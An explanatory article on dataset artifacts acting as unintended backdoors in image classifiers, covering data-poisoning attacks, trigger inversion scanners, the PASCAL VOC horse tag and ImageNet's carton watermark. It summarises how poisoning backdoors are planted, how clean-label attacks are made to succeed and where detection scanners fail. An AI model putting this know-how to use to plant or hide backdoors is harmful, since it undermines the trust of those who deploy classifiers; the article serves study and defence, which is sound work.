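# Dataset Artifacts and Spurious Shortcuts as Unintended Backdoors in Image Classifiers

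## What are dataset artifacts, shortcuts and backdoors?

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its developers do not write the rules by hand. They collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. The pictures contain more than the objects the labels name, and some of the surplus goes with particular labels. A *dataset artifact* is a feature of the images, such as a watermark, a caption or a border, that goes with a label because of how people collected the data and not because of what the label means. (A watermark, in this context, is a visible mark on a photograph, like the ones picture agencies print across their samples. The word also has a newer use, for hidden signals that make AI-generated images traceable, which is a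 different subject.)

A network can learn to treat an artifact as evidence for the label. Adding the artifact to a picture of something else may then change the prediction to the artifact's class. Backdoor attacks, studied in computer security, produce the same behaviour: an attacker tampers with a model so that a chosen pattern switches its output. In both cases the pattern is called a *trigger*. An *injected trigger* works because someone deliberately altered the training data or the model. A *natural trigger* works on a *clean model*, one trained normally on unpoisoned data. Papers also use the terms natural backdoor, natural trojan and natural vulnerability.

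### How a logo becomes evidence

Suppose a training set has ten classes of 1,000 photographs each, and one class is "lighthouse". Two hundred of the lighthouse photographs come from a stock-photo agency and have its logo in a corner. No photograph in the other nine classes has the logo, so the rule "logo, therefore lighthouse" is always right within this dataset. A missing logo is only weak evidence against a lighthouse, because 800 of the 9,800 photographs without the logo are lighthouses, or 8.2%, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. So the network still has to learn what lighthouses look like, but it can learn the logo as well.

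Training is a search for the parameters that make the total error smallest. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the data-poisoning backdoor, write it as

Θ* = the Θ that minimises the sum, over all training pictures, of loss(F_Θ(picture), label)

where F_Θ is the network with parameters Θ. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The sum contains no term for the reason behind a correct answer.

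The logo's effect on this sum can be seen in a simplified network that scores "lighthouse" by the shape of the tower and adds a weight *w* to the score when the logo is present. If the shape alone gives a foggy logo photograph a 60% probability of being a lighthouse, the loss is 0.51. With *w* = 3, the logo multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises the probability to 97% and lowers the loss to 0.03. In general, if the network gives a logo picture probability *q* of being a lighthouse, the slope of that picture's loss with respect to *w* is −(1 − *q*). The slope is negative for all 200 logo pictures and zero for the other 9,800. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, so it keeps raising *w*. A dog photograph with the logo would have a positive slope, but the dataset has no such photograph. A real network spreads the logo's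 influence over many parameters, but gradient descent strengthens it in the same way.

Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of the same collection as a test set, and about a fifth of the lighthouses in it will also carry the logo, so using the logo improves the test score too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location.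 It could also have sorted the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would score well on a test set drawn from the same source, so the score would not show which one the network had learned.

The same thing happens with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They attribute these failures to training that picks up any feature that reliably separates the classes in the data at hand. Larger datasets do not fix this, because a systematic bias in how the data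 is collected affects the added examples too.

A shortcut does not always work as a trigger. Suppose the simplified network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 95% for "dog" and 1% for "lighthouse". Pasting in the logo changes the answer only if *w* exceeds the gap between the two scores, which is the natural logarithm of 95, or about 4.6. At *w* = 3, the logo helps the network recognize foggy lighthouses, but the network still classifies this photograph as a dog. At *w* = 5, it classifies the photograph as a lighthouse. We therefore have to measure how strongly a given artifact affects images of other classes, using a measure from research on deliberate attacks.

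### Backdoors by data poisoning

In a data-poisoning backdoor, the attacker picks a target class and a trigger, adds the trigger to a small fraction of the training pictures, and makes sure those pictures carry the target label. During training, the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Gu and colleagues say the attacker needs the model to stay accurate on ordinary pictures, so that the customer doesn't reject it, and to predict the target class when the trigger is present. Their best-known example is a classifier for American street signs that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it.

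Three numbers describe such an attack. The *poisoning rate* is the altered share of the training set, and *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The *attack success rate*, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it, is

P[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

that is, the share of test pictures from outside the target class *t* that the model *f* assigns to *t* once the function *T* has added the trigger. The condition at the end is easy to drop. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, writes the formula without it. With ten equal classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would then score 10% instead of zero.

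The attacks work well. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues used a white square covering about 1% of the picture to poison four models, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for face recognition. Poisoned pictures made up 10 to 20% of the training data. The attacks succeeded 97.0% to 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Less poisoned data can be enough. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe poisoning 1% of the training data as typical and cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough on web-scale datasets.

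In *dirty-label* poisoning, the attacker stamps the trigger on pictures of other things and changes their labels to the target class. Someone checking the data might then come across a dog labelled "lighthouse". In *clean-label* poisoning, every stamped picture keeps a plausible label, so someone comparing the pictures with their labels would find nothing wrong.

The logo on the lighthouses has the same form as clean-label poisoning, though nobody intended it. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to pictures that really belonged to the target class, it mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, the attack passed 50% success on only one class. Their explanation is that a network can already classify such pictures from the object itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. This is consistent with the lighthouse example, where the slope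 for *w* has size 0.01 for a picture that the network already puts at 99%, against 0.40 for the foggy one. To make the attack work, Turner and colleagues had to make the stamped pictures harder to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding small perturbations computed to mislead a classifier.

So a logo on a fifth of one class need not become a strong trigger. The danger is probably greatest where the objects are hard to recognise without the mark, or where two classes look alike and the mark separates them. Rare marks can still be harmful, however. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) inserted a pattern into between one and 5,000 pictures of one class, in training sets of 60,000, and reports that networks do learn such rare correlations. It tested whether the correlation had a measurable effect on the network,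 which is a less demanding test than whether adding the pattern moves most pictures to that class.

### Searching a model for its triggers

Someone who downloads a finished model often has no access to its training data, so they cannot search it for stamped pictures. *Trigger inversion* needs only the model and some clean pictures. Most later scanners build on Wang and colleagues' version of the method. Trigger inversion was also arguably the most successful approach in the competitions of TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on detecting tampered models, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

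The method describes a trigger by a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern *p*, which holds colours. Adding the trigger to a picture *x* gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target class *t*, an optimiser then looks for

the m and p that minimise loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

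over the clean pictures. The loss term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to *t*. The second term is a penalty on |*m*|, the sum of the mask's values, so it favours triggers that cover little of the picture. The factor λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class *t*.

The scanner repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. Every class has some trigger, because covering a whole picture with a lighthouse will get it classified as a lighthouse, but a backdoored class should need a much smaller mask. Suppose the ten searches return masks of size 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115, with the 20 belonging to "lighthouse". The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that median distance by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard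 deviation. The *anomaly index* is a class's own distance from the median divided by this scaled value. For "lighthouse" it is 77.5 / 14.8, or about 5.2. The usual threshold is 2, and only unusually small masks count, so the scanner reports a backdoor with "lighthouse" as its target.

In the original experiments, all six poisoned models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2, but later tests on larger collections of clean models produced many false positives. The recovered patterns only roughly matched the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, the original square had a mask size of 576 and the recovered pattern had a mask size of 171, because the size penalty removes every pixel the backdoor does not need. *Pick your Poison* (2023) adds that the optimiser can also converge on a poor solution and miss a backdoor of the type the method was designed to find.

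This calculation uses the model, the clean pictures, the class and λ, and it returns a mask, a pattern and a size. It doesn't use the training pictures, their sources or the intentions of the people who handled them, so it doesn't depend on how the trigger got into the model. If an attacker had put the agency's logo on exactly those 200 lighthouse photographs, the training files would be identical, the same training run would produce the same network, and the scanner would return the same 5.2.

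Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that is trained into the model and that someone must inject, but their search doesn't test whether anyone injected it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the method in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, the smallest sticker that makes a model give a wrong answer, whether or not anyone tampered with the model. The scanner's result therefore depends on an unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean models and small in backdoored ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) leave the cause out of their definition. They say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary pictures and a single transformation moves most pictures to the target class without changing what a person would call them. The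 lighthouse model meets this definition once *w* is large enough, even with no attacker involved.

### Three kinds of natural trigger

A small trigger in a clean model can still be any of several things, and the literature often gives them all one name.

Some natural triggers are true features of the target class. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) scanned a clean model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and recovered a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Enlarged, the patch showed the eyes and beak of a junco. *Pick your Poison* shows a trigger for the class "airplane" that resembles an actual airplane, recovered from a model that recognises ten kinds of object. Khaddaj and colleagues get the answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to the picture. Such responses are hard to call a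 defect in what the model has learned, since the altered picture does contain part of the target object. Liu and colleagues consider such triggers inevitable in any model that separates two similar classes.

Other natural triggers are optimised patterns that don't resemble anything recognisable in the data. Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a clean model assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to one class. The injected trigger they compared it with was about 48 by 48 pixels. Such patches are closely related to *universal adversarial perturbations*, faint overlays that each cause errors on most pictures. They may also come partly from the data, since Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset. But no one can identify training photographs that contain the pattern, so these patches are a separate problem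 from watermarks and backgrounds. Reese and colleagues also study patch attacks on clean models separately from shortcuts that come from the dataset.

The remaining kind is the label-correlated artifact, a feature that is present in the training pictures and recognisable to a person but is not part of what the label means. Examples include the agency's logo, the metal token on the X-rays, and the photographer's tag on the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC benchmark. Backgrounds are a less clear-cut case. Grass is not part of a cow, but cows do mostly stand on grass, so the correlation can appear even in carefully collected data. Reese and colleagues give a similar example from aerial photography, in which a model learns that a soccer field indicates a schoolyard. An opponent who knew of this shortcut could build a soccer field on a military base to disguise it.

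When a scanner returns a small trigger between two classes, Liu and colleagues suggest checking how similar the classes look to a person. If they look alike, as two small birds do, the trigger probably reflects a real similarity that retraining can do little to remove. If they look nothing alike, one class in the dataset may contain too much of some feature, and better data can reduce the problem.

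## What did a horse classifier learn from a photographer's tag?

The lighthouse logo had a real counterpart in PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition in recognising objects in photographs that began in 2005. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by its organisers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes it as the accepted benchmark for object detection. The 2007 edition has 9,963 pictures and 20 classes, including horses, cars, boats and aeroplanes. A picture can belong to several classes, so a model answers yes or no for each one.

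About a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same online collection of horse photographs and have a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Researchers used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag, until *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) reported that one classifier relied on it to recognise horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied the same classifier in more detail. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers now use the name for models that get right answers from the wrong evidence.

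### Removing the tag and pasting it in

The model that learned the tag was a *Fisher vector classifier*, an older design than today's neural networks. It describes many small patches of a greyscale picture by their edges, compares them with 256 typical patch types learned from the training pictures, and records how they differ from those types on average. It does this for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quadrants, which gives roughly 330,000 numbers per picture. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model reports a horse if the total for "horse" is high.

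Each quadrant has its own numbers, so the model can learn a separate weight for something that keeps appearing in the bottom-left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues think dividing the picture this way helped the model learn the tag. They also blame the training set, which was fairly small and not very varied.

The researchers tested the model's reliance on the tag by editing pictures. In one test, they removed the tag from a horse picture that the model had classified correctly, and the model no longer detected a horse. In the other, they placed a sports car in a picture of a green meadow, and the model correctly detected no horse. When they added the tag to this picture, it detected one. The paper describes this as a change from "car" to "horse", but each class has its own yes-or-no detector, and the detailed example shows a change only in the horse detector's output.

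The tag is therefore a natural trigger, at least for that picture. It is less clear how well the tag works in general, because the result is for an example picture and not an attack success rate over a whole test set. The meadow may also have helped, since a grassy background probably suits a horse better than a car park. The unedited test pictures provide some broader evidence, because the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. But the tagged pictures came from one collection and may have been easier in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the edits.

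The benchmark score did not reveal the problem. PASCAL VOC ranks the test pictures by how strongly a model assigns them to a class and computes the *average precision*, which is 100% if every picture of the class ranks above all the others. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older Fisher vector model scored 80.45% for horses, while a deep neural network scored 81.60%. For sheep, the scores were 49.58% and 74.04%, and the averages over all 20 classes were 59.99% and 72.12%. Someone who saw only these scores might have concluded that the Fisher vector model was unusually good at recognising horses.

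### The deep network did not use the tag

The deep network in the original comparison hardly reacted when the researchers removed the horse tag, and its decision seemed to depend on the horse and rider. The tag still often comes up alongside the failures of deep networks, so readers could mistakenly conclude that a deep network had learned it. Delzer and Bender (2026), for instance, cite it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* when discussing the simple cues that deep networks prefer.

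This doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such tags, because the two models differed in several ways, any of which could explain why the network ignored the tag. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. They used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC for the network and the 2007 edition for the Fisher vector model. They also shrank the network's pictures to 256 pixels on the longest side, compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector model, so small print may have been lost.

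### How the heatmaps work

The researchers found the tag with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. It is an *attribution method*, a technique that scores each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. The scores, called relevances, should add up to the model's output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where *f(x)* is the model's output for the class in question and *d* is the number of pixel values. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Displayed as colours, the relevances form a heatmap.

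LRP starts at the output and works backwards through the model. At each layer, it divides the relevance of a unit *j* among the units *i* that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here *zᵢⱼ* is the value of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to *j*. If two units contributed 4 and 2 to an output of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. If two inputs contributed equally to the first unit, each receives a relevance of 2, and the same division continues down to the pixels.

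The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. The LRP-ε variant adds a small number to the denominator, and the LRP-αβ variant treats positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ for the network. For the Fisher vector model, they used LRP-ε and spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made the heatmaps coarser.

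To check the method, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced regions of the pictures with noise. The Fisher vector model's output fell faster when they started with the regions with the highest relevance scores than when they chose regions at random. So the heatmaps contained some information about which regions affected the output.

On tagged horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest at the tag. The same model's "boat" heatmaps highlighted the water and gave negative relevance to boats that covered it. The model classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

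They also measured how much predictions for each class depended on the object's surroundings, by dividing the average positive relevance outside the bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector model's ratio was 1.08 for boats but only 0.40 for horses, lower than for chairs or sofas. A class average can hide the effect of a small tag that appears in only a fifth of the pictures.

### Sorting the heatmaps into strategies

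A person can inspect individual heatmaps, but not those of an entire dataset. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps so that someone only has to look at a few groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to each class as follows:

1. They computed a heatmap for every test picture of the class and shrank it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
2. They linked each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, which produced a network of links.
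3. They computed the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. If the heatmaps form completely separate groups, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups. With real data, the groups usually overlap a little, so they looked for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
4. They sorted the heatmaps into groups and inspected examples from each.

The analysis sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings in another. In the remaining two it was on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking all heatmaps to the same square shape moves and stretches it differently in upright and wide pictures. The same analysis found just one main group when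 applied to the pictures themselves or to the deep network's heatmaps, so looking for clusters in the raw pictures would have missed the tag.

They already knew about the tag, however, so finding it again was a fairly easy test. SpRAy also can't determine whether a group represents a mistake. A person has to recognise that the tag is irrelevant to horses, and relevance is harder to judge for hurdles. On small datasets with strong spurious correlations, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort pictures by whether they had the misleading feature. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the correlation.

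### Aeroplanes and padded borders

SpRAy's more impressive result was a separate artifact in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. Aeroplane photographs often have plain blue sky at the top and bottom, and repeating it produced smooth blue bands. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was on these bands. Nobody had noticed this when checking the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

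The researchers then tested the finding by filling the space with mirrored image content, sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise, and by cropping the picture to a square. On average, every alternative lowered the network's "aeroplane" output for real aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it the most, and sky blue much less. For pictures of other things, adding sky-blue bands raised the "aeroplane" output. The effect was larger for about 3,800 wide pictures, which need bands at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides.

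The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, and a higher output doesn't necessarily change its answer, so these averages don't show how often the bands work as a trigger. The bands aren't in the original photographs, so someone checking only the downloaded files would not have found them.

### A controlled test with cats and dogs

The horse study found that the heatmaps highlighted the photographer's tag, and then that the tag was correlated with the label. The heatmaps may have highlighted the tag because the model had learned this correlation. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Feature salience*, using pictures in which they controlled the correlation.

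They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent logo near the top. In the *balanced* version, half of each animal's pictures had the logo, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no logos. They trained 25 small neural networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested each network on all three versions.

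The table shows the average AUROC, multiplied by 100. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing would give 50.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confounded (80% of dogs, 20% of cats) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced (50% of each) | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
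| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when the logo became equally common on cats and dogs, but only to 86.3 when no picture had the logo. The smaller drop makes sense because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On balanced pictures, the logo raises the "dog" scores of some cats above those of some dogs. When no picture has the logo, all the "dog" scores fall together, so their order changes less.

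Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five attribution methods, including both LRP variants. They used every test picture twice, with and without the logo, and measured

relative importance = average importance of a logo pixel / average importance of a pixel in the whole picture

A value of 1 means that the logo's pixels count as much as the average pixel. The values for that area were close to 1 in images without the logo and often near 2 in images with it, whichever dataset the network was trained on. Averaged over cats and dogs, the LRP-ε values were 1.9 for the confounded networks, 1.7 for the balanced ones and 2.2 for those that had never seen the logo. The corresponding LRP-αβ values were 2.0, 1.7 and 3.0. The logo stood out most in the heatmaps of networks that could not have learned anything about it.

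The study also reports R², the share of the variation in these values that a given factor accounts for. The presence of the logo in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced pictures accounted for only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without logos raises this second share to between 8% and 31%, but those networks gave the logo more importance, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a learned shortcut.

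An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the logo. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how much something stands out in the picture.

They got further evidence for this by reversing the brightness values, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But LRP-ε now gave the logo less importance than the same area without the logo, while LRP-αβ still gave it more. This is probably partly because the LRP formula multiplies each input by a weight. A pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance in the basic version. Lapuschkin and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2019 with video games that have black backgrounds, and used a different rule for the lowest layer.

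### Can the heatmaps be defended?

LRP's developers do not appear to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues as of early December 2026. They did answer an earlier criticism, based on a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the heatmaps change. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argued that the test is a poor way to rank attribution methods. They said the heatmaps should change only to some extent, because parts of the network that respond strongly to a picture are still likely to contribute strongly after the layers above them become random. Their argument doesn't address the newer experiment, which used fully trained networks whose test scores showed which ones had learned the shortcut.

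A similar argument could still be made for LRP. It is meant to divide up the output for one picture, and a feature can affect that output even if the model never learned to associate it with a class. The networks trained without logos scored 89.8 on pictures without logos but 87.1 on the balanced pictures, so the logo disturbed them. A heatmap that highlights the logo may therefore be correct about its contribution. But a highlighted logo could then mean either that the network learned a shortcut or that an unfamiliar object confused it, and these problems need different fixes.

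The experiment also has limits. Clark and colleagues ignored whether relevance was positive or negative, while the horse study looked specifically for positive relevance. They tested small neural networks but no Fisher vector models, and they didn't use SpRAy to group the heatmaps. In the horse study, the same tag was bright in one model's heatmaps but not in the other's, which is hard to explain by visual prominence alone. However, the two models used different versions of LRP and different picture sizes, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

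The conclusion about the horse classifier doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Removing the tag made the model miss a horse, and adding it to a picture of a car made the model report a horse. The rest of each picture stayed the same, so the tag must have caused the change. A heatmap with a bright corner would not have been enough to show this, because the corner might also have been bright for a model that had learned nothing from the tag. The heatmaps were still useful for deciding what to edit.

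## Why do ImageNet models read a watermark as a carton?

The horse tag misled an older kind of classifier but barely affected the deep network in the same study. Deep networks did learn a similar shortcut from ImageNet, whose "carton" class contains many photographs of cardboard boxes with a see-through Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding such a watermark to a picture of a goldfish can make a network classify it as a carton.

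### How the writing got into the dataset

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of pictures collected from the web, each with up to 1,300 training pictures and exactly 50 validation pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, examined the text on the carton pictures and found the names of carton factories and their contact people. They think the correlation between watermarks and cartons already existed on the web, where companies that make boxes put their names across their product photographs.

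*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) checked 100 random training pictures of cartons by hand and found the watermark on 42. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share is probably between a third and a half. Watermarks are much rarer in some other classes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) counted 90 among the 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smith apples, or 7%.

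Li and colleagues report that none of the 50 validation pictures of cartons has the writing. If one collection had been split at random, about 21 would have it, so chance can't explain the difference. In the lighthouse example, by contrast, the test pictures had the logo too, and the shortcut improved the score. A ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, recognises only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the missing writing, but cartons also look like crates and packets, so the missing writing may not fully explain the low score.

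Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) reported the shortcut in VGG16, another standard network, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, before Li and colleagues presented it as newly discovered. The 2020 paper adapted SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps, to ImageNet. Its version ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into groups, so a person can start with the most suspicious ones.

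The carton class has a second mark, a small Alibaba watermark in the bottom right corner. Adding it to other pictures had little effect on the network. Anders and colleagues point out that this mark appears in many classes, so it is little help in identifying any one of them, and that cropping during training probably removes it from most pictures.

The Chinese writing is harder to spot in a heatmap than the horse tag because it lies on top of the carton. A bright area there could mean that the network is using the writing or, correctly, the carton itself. Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason earlier work missed the shortcut. Editing the pictures avoids this ambiguity.

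### The ImageNet-W test

ImageNet-W is a copy of ImageNet's validation set in which Li and colleagues added the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times, to all 50,000 pictures. They used text that doesn't come from the training pictures because they wanted to know whether the presence of writing was enough to mislead a model.

Networks usually receive pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the six characters are each 36 pixels high and form a strip across the middle that takes up about 15% of the picture. The strokes are thin, so they cover much less. They are white and half transparent, so each pixel under a stroke becomes roughly the average of its old colour and white. In the trigger formula from the first section, the mask *m* is about 0.5 on the strokes and 0 everywhere else.

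Li and colleagues compare each model's results with and without the writing, using three main measures:

- the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes
- the rise in the average probability that the model gives to "carton", over all pictures
- the change in accuracy on the 50 carton pictures

The rise in carton probability is the closest figure to an attack success rate, but it doesn't show how often the model predicts "carton". A model that gives "carton" a probability of 8% for every picture has the same average as one that gives it 100% for 8% of the pictures and 0% for the rest, though the first model might never predict "carton".

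The table shows some of the results. ViT models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. ResNet and RegNet are convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across the picture.

| Model | Training | Accuracy without writing (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Rise in carton probability (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
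| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| MoCo v3 (ResNet-50) | ImageNet pictures without labels, then a last layer with labels | 74.6 | −20.7 | +2.94 | +44 |
| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet labels | 80.8 | −14.1 | +3.74 | +32 |
| SEER (RegNet-32gf) | A billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet labels | 83.3 | −6.5 | +0.56 | +18 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 79.6 | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
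| MAE (ViT-H/14) | ImageNet pictures without labels, then with labels | 86.9 | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14) | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet labels | 88.5 | −3.1 | +0.35 | +18 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's collection of web pictures and captions | 76.5 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | LAION-2B, a public collection of web pictures and captions | 77.9 | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

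All of these models became less accurate overall but better at recognising cartons. Adding the writing raised the ResNet-50's carton accuracy from 48% to 88% (from 24 to 44 of the 50 pictures). This is good evidence that the model had learned to treat the writing as a sign of a carton.

The drop in overall accuracy measures the carton shortcut less directly. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but its average carton probability rose by only 7.56, so most of the new errors were probably answers other than "carton". The watermark also covers part of the object and may suggest other classes.

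The writing helps the ViT-L/16 recognise cartons without easily misleading it about other objects. The model recognised 17 more cartons with the writing than without, nearly as large a gain as the ResNet-50's 20, but its carton probability over all pictures rose by less than a point. In terms of the lighthouse example, the weight *w* on the mark is large enough to decide doubtful cases but usually too small to outweigh a clearly visible object.

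These carton scores are based on only 50 pictures, and a model that already recognises most cartons has less room to improve. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures, and found similar drops in overall accuracy. That set has only ten carton pictures, so one picture changes the carton score by ten percentage points.

### Does the wording matter?

Li and colleagues also tried other texts on the ResNet-50:

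| Text | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

They conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and its content does not. The meaning of the words does seem irrelevant, but their shapes clearly matter. The East Asian scripts raised carton accuracy by 18 to 40 points, while the English and Arabic texts raised it by 4 to 8. The Arabic text lowered overall accuracy more than the Chinese numbers did but barely raised carton accuracy, which is another reason to keep the two measures separate. The comparison is rough because the texts also differ in length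 and in how densely their strokes fill the strip.

Of the seven texts, the one in ImageNet-W did the most damage, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose it. It also looks the most like the writing in the training pictures. The headline scores are therefore close to the worst case among these texts.

### Why models trained on other data are affected

Most of the models in the comparison learned from ImageNet's labels, even if they started with other data. MoCo v3 first learned to describe pictures without labels. To turn it into a classifier, researchers kept the network fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures, a procedure called *linear probing*. If the network's description of a picture includes whether there is writing on it, the new layer can learn to connect the writing with cartons. SEER, MAE and SWAG could also have learned this connection, because they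 went through *fine-tuning*, in which the whole network continues to learn from the labelled pictures.

CLIP is different because Li and colleagues tested it without any training on ImageNet's labels. It learned from web pictures and their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class name. If it connects the writing with cartons, it must have learned this from the web. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a public collection used to train some versions of CLIP. The sellers' photographs probably ended up in both ImageNet and LAION.

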